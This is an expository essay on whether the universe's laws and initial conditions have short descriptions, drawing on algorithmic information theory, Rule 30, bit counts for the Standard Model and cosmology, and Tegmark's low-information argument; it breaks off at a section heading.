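# Whether the universe has a short description from which an agent inside it could infer its initial conditions

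## The question and the terms needed to state it

Physics explains events using laws, which turn one state of the world into the next, and an initial state for the laws to act on. Some physicists and computer scientists have supposed that the laws and the initial state are both short enough to write down in a modest number of symbols, and that everything else could be calculated from them. Some have also supposed that an agent inside the universe could infer both from what it observes. Some theories of induction, several proposals in cosmology, and at least one plan for aligning AI with human wishes rest on suppositions of this kind. Judging these suppositions takes a little philosophy of science, some cosmology, and above all algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a description can be.

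### Laplace's demon and Wigner's division

The French mathematician Laplace described an earlier version of this idea in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and that is vast enough to analyse all these data. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to this being, which later writers named Laplace's demon. Laplace assumed that the demon already knows the state of the universe, and he did not place it inside the universe whose motions it calculates. Human minds have to find things out, and Laplace expected them to remain "infinitely removed" from the demon however far science progressed.

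Laplace did not assume that the state has a short description, either. In *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, the physicist James Hartle estimated that a fairly coarse classical description of the visible universe at one moment would fill about $10^{81}$ compact discs, more than could be made from all the matter in the planets, stars and galaxies. In a deterministic classical theory, the initial state must already contain every present detail, so its description would have to be just as long. Hartle granted that every leaf and every thought might compress into a very short program, but he wrote that "even Laplace did not propose such a thing" and knew of no evidence for it.

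The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the classic statement of the split between laws and initial conditions. In an extract reprinted in *Classic texts* (2003), he wrote that the world is too complicated for the human mind to grasp whole, so people set the complications aside, call them initial conditions, and look for simple laws in what remains. He thought this was one of the most fruitful abstractions the mind has made, but that it probably has limits. In his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), he called the laws "precise beyond anything reasonable" and said that we know virtually nothing about the initial conditions.

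Kiefer (2014), in *On the Concept of Law in Physics*, quotes that lecture and cautions that determinism does not guarantee predictability. The fundamental laws are differential equations, so a complete state at one time determines the state at every other time, earlier or later. But in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, which is why nobody can calculate the motions of the planets more than about four million years ahead.

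Vidal (2010), in *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics*, restated Wigner's division between laws and initial conditions in terms of compression. Laws are the part of our knowledge that we can compress, and initial conditions are the data we do not know how to compress. On this reading, the border moves whenever a new theory explains a number that physicists used to put in by hand, because that number changes from an initial condition to a consequence of law. The border is also blurred in cosmology, since nobody can rerun the universe from a different start and see which features persist.

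### Measuring the length of a description

Fix a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains that a string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a program for it needs little more than the number 1,000,000, which can be shortened to 10⁶. The Mandelbrot set shows new detail at every magnification, but it also has very low complexity because one simple rule generates all of it, so the amount of visible detail is a poor guide to complexity.

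The choice of computer makes only a limited difference. Suppose another machine $T$ prints $x$ from a program $q$. Then $U$ can print $x$ from a program that consists of instructions for imitating $T$ followed by $q$. Hence $K_U(x) \le K_T(x) + b_T$, where $b_T$ is the length of the instructions, which depends on $T$ but not on $x$. This is the invariance theorem, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves it this way.

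That constant matters to any claim that the laws of nature are short. A difference of a thousand bits between two computers is negligible for a file of a billion bits, but large if the laws themselves take only a thousand or so. And for any single string, however messy, one can design a universal computer that has the string built in and prints it in response to a one-bit program. "Short" therefore has to be judged on a computer that was not designed around the string in question, and the theorem gives no criterion for choosing one.

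Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but only $2^{n-c}-1$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be compressed by more than ten bits, whatever $n$ is. In algorithmic information theory, a string counts as random if it is incompressible.

No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds some number $B$, and print that string. The second program would need only about $2\log_2 B$ bits plus a constant. For large $B$ that is less than $B$, so the string would have a description shorter than its shortest description. As a result, an observer has no general method for proving that a string is complex, though it can prove that a string is simple by exhibiting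 a short program for it.

The universal prior turns program length into probability. Imagine feeding $U$ a program made of coin flips, where programs mark their own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. (Without that condition, as Bédard shows, the probabilities add up to infinity.) A given program of $\ell$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the resulting weight of a string $x$ as

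$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, predicts the next bit $b$ from the ratio of two such weights, $M(xb)/M(x)$. In effect, it keeps every program that reproduces the data so far and counts shorter ones more heavily. Its total prediction error is bounded when a computable process generates the data. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that any predictor that meets Solomonoff's bound is uncomputable.

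### Quantum states and agents inside the world

Strings are not physical states, and the best current theory of physical states is quantum mechanics. In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes the state of a system, and the wave function of the universe describes the state of everything. It changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so the wave function at one time determines it at all other times. But it gives only probabilities for most particular events. Hartle points out that this allows the initial state to have a short description in a way that classical physics does not. Stephen Hawking's proposal for the initial wave function takes about 45 keystrokes to type, or perhaps 10 to 20 megabytes including the textbooks that explain the symbols, but it predicts few things with near certainty.

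A density matrix is a more general kind of quantum state than a wave function. A wave function can combine "spin up" and "spin down" in one definite way. A density matrix can also represent an even mixture of the two with no definite combination. An even mixture of very many wave functions may be far easier to specify than one of them picked at random, just as "all rows of a thousand cells" is shorter than a list of the cells in one random row.

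On the many-worlds view, the wave function comes to contain many nearly independent histories, called branches, instead of settling on one outcome of a quantum event. Each branch looks classical from within. The physicist Max Tegmark suggested that this branching could make a simple universe appear complex.

The observers are also physical. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what follows from this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. She is an embedded agent because she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

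Theories of ideal reasoning mostly describe agents like Alexei. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that chooses its actions using the universal prior. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI also considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, which excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that the true environment is then outside the set AIXI considers, so theorems that assume otherwise do not apply.

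Demski and Garrabrant conclude that Emmy cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about her world. That conclusion needs qualifying if the world has a short description, because Emmy could easily store the description. She still could not store the world it generates, and she would have to compute much of that world to check the description against what she sees.

### Rule 30

A toy universe makes these distinctions easier to handle. A cellular automaton of the simplest kind is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so eight bits specify the rule completely. Here is Rule 30, which gets its name because 00011110 is 30 in binary:

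| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In words: if the centre and right cells are both white, copy the left cell, and otherwise reverse it.

A cellular automaton starts with one black cell in an endless white row. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the next rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. After a thousand rows the pattern is a triangle of a million cells. A program for the whole triangle needs eight bits for the rule, a few for the start, about ten for the number of rows, and a fixed routine for running automata. The triangle is therefore very simple as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

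The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and does not look simple. Wolfram (2019), who invented the rule, said in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column seems random and offered prizes for settling in what sense it is. The prize questions, still open in September 2026, are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether 1s and 0s occur equally often in it, and how much work it takes to find the $n$th cell. That month Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never becomes all 1s or all 0s from some point on, but the proof does not rule out a repeating pattern of two or more cells. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) used the first 131,072 cells to show that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, would need at least 8,191 states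 to generate the column from the binary digits of the step number, read from the last digit. Running the rule directly to the $n$th cell takes about $n^2$ cell updates, according to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), and nobody knows whether a much faster method exists.

The start can be changed while the rule stays the same, by tossing a coin for the colour of each of $n$ neighbouring cells and leaving the rest white. The start row then almost certainly takes about $n$ bits to describe, because almost all such rows are incompressible. For $n = 1000$, the description of the universe grows from a few dozen bits (plus the fixed routine) to more than a thousand. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) proves that two rows that differ in finitely many cells never become the same row under Rule 30, so a complete later row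 still identifies the start. To the eye, the inside of the pattern looks much as it did before.

An observer who sees only one column can infer much less about the start row than one who sees whole rows. Suppose this observer knows the rule and has recorded 1, 1, 0, the first three cells of the centre column. Only the centre cell of the start row and the two cells on each side of it can affect these three. Working backwards through the rule shows that the centre cell was black and the two cells on its left were white, but the two on its right could have been either colour. Four starts therefore fit the record, 00100, 00101, 00110 and 00111, and the observer cannot tell which is the true one.

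Longer records leave more possible starts, because each further step gives the observer one bit but adds two unknown cells that could have mattered. Condrey's triangular uniqueness lemma implies that, for any record and any starting values of the cells on the right, exactly one set of starting values on the left fits. A record of $T$ cells therefore leaves $2^{T-1}$ possible starts for the $2T-1$ cells that could have mattered. For a hundred steps, that is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ possible starts.

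So if the whole start row is random, all records of a given length are equally likely, and an observer who knows the law still cannot predict the next cell better than chance. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves part of this, that each cell is then black with probability one half, and states that the result does not carry over to a start row with one black cell.

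An observer who doesn't know the rule cannot infer it from the record either. Condrey's lemma relies only on the facts that influence travels at most one cell per step and that reversing the left cell always reverses the outcome. Sixteen of the 256 rules of this kind have the second property, so each fits every possible record equally well, given a suitable start.

The observer can narrow down the start by assuming something about it. Suppose the observer knows the rule and considers the hypothesis that the start was one black cell, giving it a description length of 30 bits and so a prior probability of $2^{-30}$. The rival hypothesis, a random start, gives any particular record of a hundred cells a probability of $2^{-100}$. If the record matches the centre column exactly, the single black cell is favoured by a factor of about $2^{70}$. This is a small example of Solomonoff induction, and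 it works very well here. But the observer had to assume that starts with short descriptions are more likely, because the column alone is also compatible with an astronomical number of starts with long descriptions.

### Wolfram's conjecture and the four claims

Wolfram proposes that the universe runs on a simple rule, and in *Initial conditions [for the universe]*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*, he writes that he suspects "the initial conditions will turn out to be simple" too, like those of the automaton with one black cell. He thinks traces of that simplicity ought to show in the distribution of galaxies or in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, but gives two reasons why they might not. We probably see only a tiny fraction of the universe, which makes an overall regularity very hard to recognise. The present phase of the universe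 may also have followed earlier phases, in which case its effective initial conditions could be complicated even though the original ones were simple.

Wolfram's doubt shows that "the universe is simple" conflates four claims. The first two are that the laws have a short description and that the initial state does too. The third is that, once the universe is specified, it takes few bits to specify the agent's location and branch. The fourth is that an agent inside the universe can infer the laws and the initial state.

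A short law is not enough to let an observer infer the initial conditions. In the example with random initial conditions, the observer knows the law, which takes only eight bits to describe, but their ignorance of the initial conditions still grows with every step.

An agent's location has to be described separately from the laws and the initial conditions, because a part can take more bits to describe than the whole. Picking one cell out of the million in the triangle takes about 20 bits, more than the rule itself. Arbital makes the same point about the Earth, which would take a huge number of extra bits to locate within a multiverse that grew out of simple laws. Even when the location has a short description, the agent may not know it. "The column under the black cell" is a short description, but an observer in that column sees only a sequence of colours, with no label identifying the column.

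Even if the rule, the start row and the observer's location all have short descriptions, an agent who prefers short hypotheses may not be able to infer the start row. Suppose the start row contains two black cells, the second $10^{100}$ cells to the right of the first, and the observer sits in the column under the first. The start row has a short description because the number $10^{100}$ does. Influence travels one cell per step, so for the first $10^{100}$ steps the observer's record is identical to the record from a single black cell. An agent using Solomonoff induction will settle on the single cell, the simpler hypothesis, and will predict every observation in that period correctly while being wrong about the initial state. The period can be made arbitrarily long by placing the second cell farther away. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the general point that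 good prediction does not require identifying the true distribution.

An observer can sometimes infer initial conditions that have no short description. If the observer sees the centre column and knows every cell on the right half of the start row, they can use Condrey's lemma to work out the left half, one cell for each recorded step, even if coin tosses produced it.

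## How many bits the known laws of physics take

Nobody knows whether the real universe has a rule as short as the eight bits of Rule 30. But the known laws of physics agree with almost every experiment, and they come from three theories. The Standard Model covers all the known particles and every force except gravity, general relativity covers gravity, and ΛCDM covers the history of the universe. Together, these laws take an estimated few hundred bits or a few tens of thousands, depending on how much mathematics the computer already has built in.

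### Yudkowsky's 500 bits

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, imagined a program that starts from the laws of physics and computes the whole universe, including every quantum branch. He wrote that the Kolmogorov complexity of all this would be "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics". He gave no calculation and included no bits for the initial state. Later in the same essay, he used 400 bits for a program as compact as our laws.

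Readers who later looked for the source of the 500-bit figure concluded that it was a guess. One thought it might have come from string theory. Another pointed out that the constants of nature, of which there are about 26, would take 20 to 30 bits each and so use up all 500 bits. The reader who had raised the question wanted to leave out the initial state, expecting a description of more than $10^{82}$ atoms to be absurdly long, and someone replied that the initial state contained no atoms. Nobody in the discussion produced a full count.

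### Symmetries and fields

Written out in full, the central equation of the Standard Model has hundreds of terms, but a short recipe generates them. The equation is a Lagrangian, an expression from which physicists can derive how every field changes. To build it, they specify the symmetries, the fields, and how the symmetries act on each field, then include every renormalizable term the symmetries allow. A term is renormalizable if physicists can absorb the infinities it causes into a finite number of measured constants. Only fairly simple combinations of fields meet this condition.

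The recipe needs one correction because, with the original list of fields, it gives neutrinos no mass, and experiments show that they have some. Physicists can add new fields or allow a non-renormalizable term. They don't know which is right, but either should take only a few bits to state.

Before anyone had observed the Higgs boson, Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh estimated in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it* how many bits it takes to specify the model's symmetry, spacetime dimensions and particles. They counted $\log_2 N$ bits for a choice among $N$ alternatives no more complicated than the actual one. There are about $2^6$ possible symmetry structures up to the size of the real one, so the symmetry takes 6 bits. Three dimensions of space and one of time are one option out of nine, which takes about 3 bits. The matter particles take the most bits, about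 92, because they fall into 15 groups, each of which could have had any of 78 combinations of charges. The Higgs field and the spins bring the total to 115 bits.

They then cut the 115 bits to 21 by finding a pattern in the charges. Only one set of charges meets four conditions: the charges are small, they obey a certain rule linking electric charge to the charges of the other forces, quantum effects do not spoil the symmetry, and no particle can have a mass without the Higgs field. The description therefore doesn't need to list the charges. The linking rule takes only 2 bits, because one can express it by specifying the symmetry slightly more fully, and it saves between 37 and 55 bits.

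General relativity adds only about 10 bits by this count, 2 for its structure and 8 for the strange smallness of the cosmological constant. But Nielsen and colleagues counted no bits for quantum mechanics, the symmetry of space and time in relativity, or the idea of a gauge theory (the type of theory to which the Standard Model belongs). They could not count the alternatives to these principles because they could not say what those alternatives were.

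### The constants

The recipe does not fix the numbers in front of the terms. Some constants, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, only set the units of measurement and take no bits. The remaining pure numbers are usually counted as 26: three force strengths, two numbers for the Higgs field, nine masses of quarks and charged leptons (the electron and its two heavier relatives), four numbers for how quarks mix, seven for neutrinos, and the cosmological constant.

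Franceschini, Strumia and Wulzer (2022), in *The collider landscape*, priced such constants by how precisely experimenters have measured them. A constant measured as $\mu$ with uncertainty $\sigma$ carries

$$\log_2\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}}$$

bits. The top quark's coupling to the Higgs field, 0.94 ± 0.03, carries only about 3. Their list has 29 numbers, because it includes five cosmological parameters and only five of the seven for neutrinos. They counted in digits to base $e$, which the table converts to bits.

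| Constants | How many | Bits, counting leading zeros | Bits, without leading zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force strengths | 3 | 53 | 52 |
| Higgs self-coupling | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Quark masses | 6 | 72 | 17 |
| Charged-lepton masses | 3 | 104 | 68 |
| Quark mixing | 4 | 30 | 16 |
| Neutrinos | 5 | 66 | 13 |
| Higgs scale and vacuum energy | 2 | 535 | 14 |
| Cosmological parameters | 5 | 74 | 27 |
| All (rounded separately) | 29 | 945 | 216 |

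The two totals differ mainly because of the Higgs scale and the vacuum energy, which are tiny fractions in the natural units of gravity. The vacuum energy is around $10^{-120}$, which takes well over a hundred zeros to write as a decimal. A program can write the exponent instead, which takes about 8 bits. The better figure for Kolmogorov complexity is therefore 216 bits plus a few bits per constant for exponents, or a little over 300 bits.

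This number of bits depends as much on how precisely physicists have measured the constants as on nature. The three charged-lepton masses take four times as many bits as the six quark masses because experimenters know them far more precisely, and each better experiment adds bits. A theory can reduce the number by deriving one constant from others. Niels Bohr showed that a constant in the spectrum of hydrogen follows from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that this removed about 4 bits of unexplained information at the time. Nobody has a comparable formula for most of the 26 constants.

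### Six numbers for cosmology, and inflation

ΛCDM has six fitted parameters. Three set the amounts of ordinary matter and dark matter and the scale of distances today. The fourth, the optical depth, measures how much of the cosmic microwave background scattered off gas on its way to us. It depends on when the first stars formed, so a sufficiently powerful computer could calculate it from the other parameters. Cosmologists fit it only because they can't do that calculation.

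The remaining two describe the initial state and are not laws at all. The early universe was almost perfectly smooth, with differences in density of roughly one part in 100,000, which gravity later amplified into galaxies. The parameter $A_s$ gives the overall strength of these differences, and $n_s$ gives how the strength varies with size:

$$P(k) = A_s\left(\frac{k}{k_0}\right)^{n_s-1}$$

Here $k$ is larger for smaller structures, and $k_0$ is an agreed reference scale. If $n_s$ were exactly 1, the differences would be equally strong at every size. Its actual value is about 0.965, so they are slightly weaker at small sizes.

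Most cosmologists trace these differences to inflation, a proposed burst of accelerating expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second. In the simplest versions, the energy of a field that filled all of space drove the expansion. Under quantum theory, such a field cannot be perfectly uniform, and the expansion stretched its microscopic fluctuations to astronomical size. Because of these fluctuations, inflation ended slightly earlier in some places than in others, which left those places with slightly different densities. Simple versions predict a pattern that looks random and has almost the same strength at every size, which matches observations. However, nobody has identified the field, and specifying its properties would make the laws longer.

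$A_s$ and $n_s$ take very few bits, but they give only the statistics of the primordial density fluctuations. They do not determine where any galaxy formed, just as the description "a thousand fair coin tosses" does not determine how each coin landed. Recording the actual fluctuations would take enormously more bits.

### Whether dark energy needs two more numbers

ΛCDM assumes that dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, has a constant density. In 2025 a survey in Arizona, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), published measurements of 14 million galaxies that suggest otherwise. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio $w$ of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 in ΛCDM. The rival model lets it change as the universe expands:

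$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today.

The evidence that dark energy changes over time weakened between 2025 and late 2026. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that DESI's data, combined with data from the microwave background and supernovae, originally disagreed with ΛCDM by up to 4.2 standard deviations. Better calibration of the supernova data has reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4, and physicists usually require 5 for a discovery. The Bayesian odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) cautions that the data may fit certain values of $w_0$ and $w_a$ better without showing that dark energy really changes.

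Experts remain divided over the result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that he is more than 99.998% confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. DESI's analysis of its full five years of data is due in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

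Whether dark energy changes over time hardly affects the bit count. One recent fit gives $w_0 = -0.803 \pm 0.054$ and $w_a = -0.72 \pm 0.21$, and at that precision the two numbers together take about 6 bits. A physical explanation could take more bits than the two numbers do. In the fits, $w$ was below −1 in the past, and the simplest theories of changing dark energy, which add one new field, do not allow that. Lahav and Shah ask whether physicists should accept contrived physics to replace ΛCDM.

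### From a specification to a program

The symmetries and fields take 21 to 115 bits, the structure of gravity takes 2, and the constants take about 300, for a total of about 320 to 420 bits. Yudkowsky's guess was therefore quite good, if the count is for a reader who already knows quantum field theory. A program for a bare computer would also have to include instructions for arithmetic, fields, the symmetries, and turning a Lagrangian into predictions. Hartle's two figures for Hawking's initial state, 45 keystrokes alone or 10 to 20 megabytes with the textbooks, differ for the same reason.

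Nobody has written the complete program, so its length is uncertain. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's figure had simulated the strong nuclear force in a few hundred lines of code, and expected the rest of the Standard Model to need only a few more. Another inferred from this an upper limit of a few dozen kilobits, which a determined programmer could lower.

That limit is probably too optimistic. Such simulations replace continuous space and time with a grid, and the weak force is very hard to put on a grid because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Nielsen and colleagues listed this difficulty among the paradoxes of the Standard Model. Simulations of the strong force also usually compute averages rather than follow a quantum state through time, and the program would still need to include gravity. Even so, a program of 30,000 bits is shorter than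 many emails, and nothing suggests that the code would run to billions of bits.

### What it costs to pick out one string vacuum

String theory might explain the constants, but the explanation could be longer than the list. It seems to allow an enormous number of vacua, meaning stable states of empty space, each with its own particles and constants. A common rough estimate is $10^{500}$. Giving each vacuum a number and stating which one we live in takes

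$$\log_2 10^{500} = 500 \times 3.32 \approx 1{,}660 \text{ bits,}$$

which is several times the cost of listing the symmetries, fields and constants directly. The reader who traced Yudkowsky's 500 bits to string theory had written $2^{500}$ vacua instead of $10^{500}$. Another objected that the index is useless without the theory, like a page number without the book, so the length of string theory has to be added.

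The index takes more bits than the list, but it would fix every constant to unlimited precision and explain why the particles are what they are. Our vacuum could have an unusually short description, for example if it were the simplest one of some kind, but nobody has found such a description.

An agent inside the universe could not determine the index from present measurements. If the vacua were spread evenly over the possible values of the constants, about $10^{215}$ of them would still fit everything measured so far, by Franceschini and colleagues' more generous count, which includes leading zeros. They add that physicists cannot yet compute vacua that lack supersymmetry (a symmetry that experiments have not found), or even tell whether such vacua exist.

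### Objections to the count

The physical constants may have no finite description. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so almost all real numbers have digits that no program can print. If the strength of electromagnetism is one of these numbers, an exact statement of the laws is infinitely long. In a chaotic classical system, changing a digit far past the decimal point eventually alters the whole course of events, which weakens the usual reply that such digits make no difference.

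Quantum theory tolerates larger errors in the constants if the goal is to predict the wave function of everything rather than a single history. When a constant is wrong by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the error in the wave function after a time $t$ is at most roughly $\varepsilon E t/\hbar$, where $E$ is the total energy and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. For the matter in the visible universe over its whole age, $Et/\hbar$ is around $10^{121}$, so about 400 binary digits of each constant would suffice. This estimate ignores gravity and the expansion of space. All 26 constants would then take about 10,000 bits, which is far more than the measured digits take but still a short file.

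Another objection is that physicists lack a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, so the laws being counted cannot be the final ones. The final laws could be shorter, if they explained the constants, or longer. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the Standard Model is what remains of some deeper theory at low energies. They also warn that several deeper theories, some simple and some complicated, might lead to exactly the same physics at the energies we can reach. In that case, even an agent that knew the Standard Model perfectly could choose between them only by its preference for simplicity.

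The number of bits also depends on the choice of computer, as it does for any single string, so a count of 400 bits is meaningless unless one specifies what is built into the computer. But this choice has a limited effect on inference. Suppose the laws take 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes, on some reasonable machine. Once they shorten an agent's description of its observations by more than that, the total description, including the laws, is shorter than it would be without them. The choice of computer matters much more when the agent has to choose between two fundamental theories that fit the data equally well and differ in length by only a hundred bits.

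Finally, it may be impossible to find the shortest formulation. In *Uncomputability and physical law*, Lloyd (2013) applies the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity to the search for a theory of everything, which he defines as the most concise description of all the physical laws. He concludes that the most concise expression of the Standard Model, or even of Maxwell's equations, is uncomputable.

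Lloyd's conclusion is a little too strong for a single set of laws. The proof rules out a method that finds the shortest description of every string, but physicists could still find the shortest version of one particular law, though they generally could not prove it was the shortest. Every count here is therefore an upper limit, and someone could still find a shorter formulation.

Lloyd also shows that the search becomes possible in principle if one considers only laws whose predictions a computer can work out reasonably quickly. One can then test every candidate program in order of length and drop any that takes too long. This restricted problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check but finding one probably takes exponentially long. Ordinary computers have no known fast method for simulating complex quantum systems, so the restriction would exclude the Standard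 Model unless quantum computers are also allowed.

### Whether laws compress data at all

All this assumes that a law is a kind of compression. The physicist Paul Davies argued that the positions of the planets over many years are compressible because Newton's laws link them all to the positions and velocities at one moment. *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013) treats the comparison of laws with programs as only a metaphor, though one that can support a precise model of complexity. In *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (2019), the philosopher Wheeler goes further and defines a law of nature as an algorithm in the best possible compression of nature's data.

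James McAllister, another philosopher, denies that laws compress data. He argues that raw data are incompressible because they contain the effects of friction, vibration, impurities and the observer's mistakes. One of his examples is the formula that Johann Balmer found in 1884 for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. It agreed with Balmer's data to one part in 40,000, which McAllister considers impressive, but did not reproduce them exactly.

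Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied that a law doesn't have to reproduce data exactly to compress them. Sending the law together with the small differences between its predictions and the measurements takes fewer bits than sending the raw data. McAllister's own example supports them. Its formula matches the measured wavelengths to one part in 40,000, so it supplies about the first 15 bits of each one. Stating the formula and its one constant takes a fixed number of bits, and the savings exceed that number after a modest number of spectral lines.

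McAllister answered that in an infinite universe the list of differences would also be infinite, so nothing would get shorter. Wheeler responded that nobody has established that the universe is infinite. But McAllister's objection fails even if it is, because compression of an endless stream is judged by the number of bits per measurement, and this would still be 15 bits lower.

McAllister also claims that raw data pass statistical tests of randomness. Wheeler points out that the digits of π pass such a test too, although a short program prints them. This example is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it does not show that a short program can produce the measurements.

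Wheeler uses Rule 30 to answer McAllister's point about disturbances. Small regions of the pattern look irregular, and anyone who saw only one of them would probably fail to compress it, but eight bits and a single black cell generate the whole pattern. He infers that a universe full of local disturbances could be highly compressible if seen from beginning to end. This requires the universe to have started simply, rather than from something like a random row of cells. Wheeler's definition of a law also allows for a complex start, since it sets no limit on how much extra data, such as initial conditions, the best compression needs. His theory therefore supports the claim that the laws are short but leaves open how long a description of the initial state would be.

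Quantum events raise the same issue. If their outcomes are truly random, no law can shorten a record of fair quantum coin tosses. Wheeler thinks the laws would then be probabilistic and would probably lose some of the data, and he mentions the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's proposal that a deterministic cellular automaton underlies quantum mechanics. But a probabilistic law can compress a record without losing anything. If one outcome has a probability of 99 percent, a code that gives short labels to long runs of that outcome needs only about 0.08 bits per event on average, instead of 1. The remaining bits specify which outcomes occurred. On the many-worlds view, the description of the universe doesn't need them, because the wave function contains every outcome, but they are part of the information needed to specify which branch the record comes from.

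## Tegmark's argument that the universe contains almost no information

If every result of a quantum event occurs in some branch, a description of the whole universe can leave the results out. Tegmark (1996) used this point in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?* to argue that the whole universe may take very few bits to describe, and that nearly all the information we seem to see exists only from the viewpoint of observers inside it. An exact classical description of anything in continuous space takes infinitely many bits, because a single real number can have endless digits. Some physicists had responded by proposing that space is a grid, but Tegmark thought it could still be continuous.

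### From a smooth beginning to a lumpy sky

Tegmark assumes that shortly after the big bang the wave function of the universe was the same at every place and in every direction. He also assumes that it was simple, meaning that a short program can compute it. Given a possible arrangement of the world, the program returns the wave function's value for that arrangement to any required accuracy.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents such a state from being perfectly smooth. Tegmark compares this to a pencil balanced on its tip. In classical physics, a pencil that is exactly upright and exactly still stays balanced forever. In quantum mechanics it can't be both, so it falls, and its wave function comes to include a fall in every direction. Likewise, the density of matter in the early universe could not be both exactly even and exactly unchanging, so the wave function combined a huge number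 of slightly uneven arrangements.

Gravity amplified the unevenness, because a slightly denser region pulls in matter and becomes denser. The process is chaotic, so arrangements that began with microscopic differences ended up with planets in different places. For example, the Earth formed a metre further north in one than in another.

Tegmark also assumes that the Schrödinger equation holds for every isolated system, including the universe, so nothing ever reduces these arrangements to one. Decoherence explains why we don't see planets in two places at once. Light that bounces off a planet carries away a record of where the planet is, and after that its alternative positions can no longer interfere in practice. Even the faint microwave background and neutrinos from the sun are enough to localize an object the size of a bowling ball to within a small fraction of an atomic radius. An observer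 who looks at the planet joins the superposition, and each version of the observer sees the planet in one place.

The total wave function keeps its original symmetry because gravity works the same way everywhere. The clumps appear in it only as correlations. Tegmark uses the example of a universe in which all matter has gathered into uniform lumps the size of the Earth. Every point in space would still be equally likely to lie inside a lump, but if one point were inside a lump, a point a metre away almost certainly would be too.

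### Why the whole stays simple and its parts do not

A program that computes today's wave function needs only the initial wave function, the laws, the time that has passed, and a routine for solving the equations. About 400 bits are enough to state the time, by the same rough estimate that gave 400 bits for each constant of nature. The program might take extremely long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the number of bits in the program.

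A chaotic calculation needs exponentially more digits the further ahead it goes, but chaos affects only descriptions of parts of the universe, such as the position of one planet within a branch. The description of the whole avoids this problem because the Schrödinger equation is linear, and two wave functions that start out close together stay equally close. Tegmark's argument relies on chaos to turn microscopic differences into different skies, and on linearity to make the whole much easier to compute.

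Tegmark illustrates the argument with two comparisons. One is the Mandelbrot set, whose endless detail all comes from repeating the rule $z \mapsto z^2 + c$. This comparison doesn't explain why a part should take more bits to describe than the whole, because the formula and a few coordinates are enough to specify a patch of the image.

A uniform probability distribution between 0 and 1 is easy to describe, since it equals 1 on that interval and 0 everywhere else. But a number drawn from it almost certainly has an infinite sequence of digits that no program can generate. The extra information comes entirely from picking out one member of a simple collection.

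### A billion quantum coin tosses

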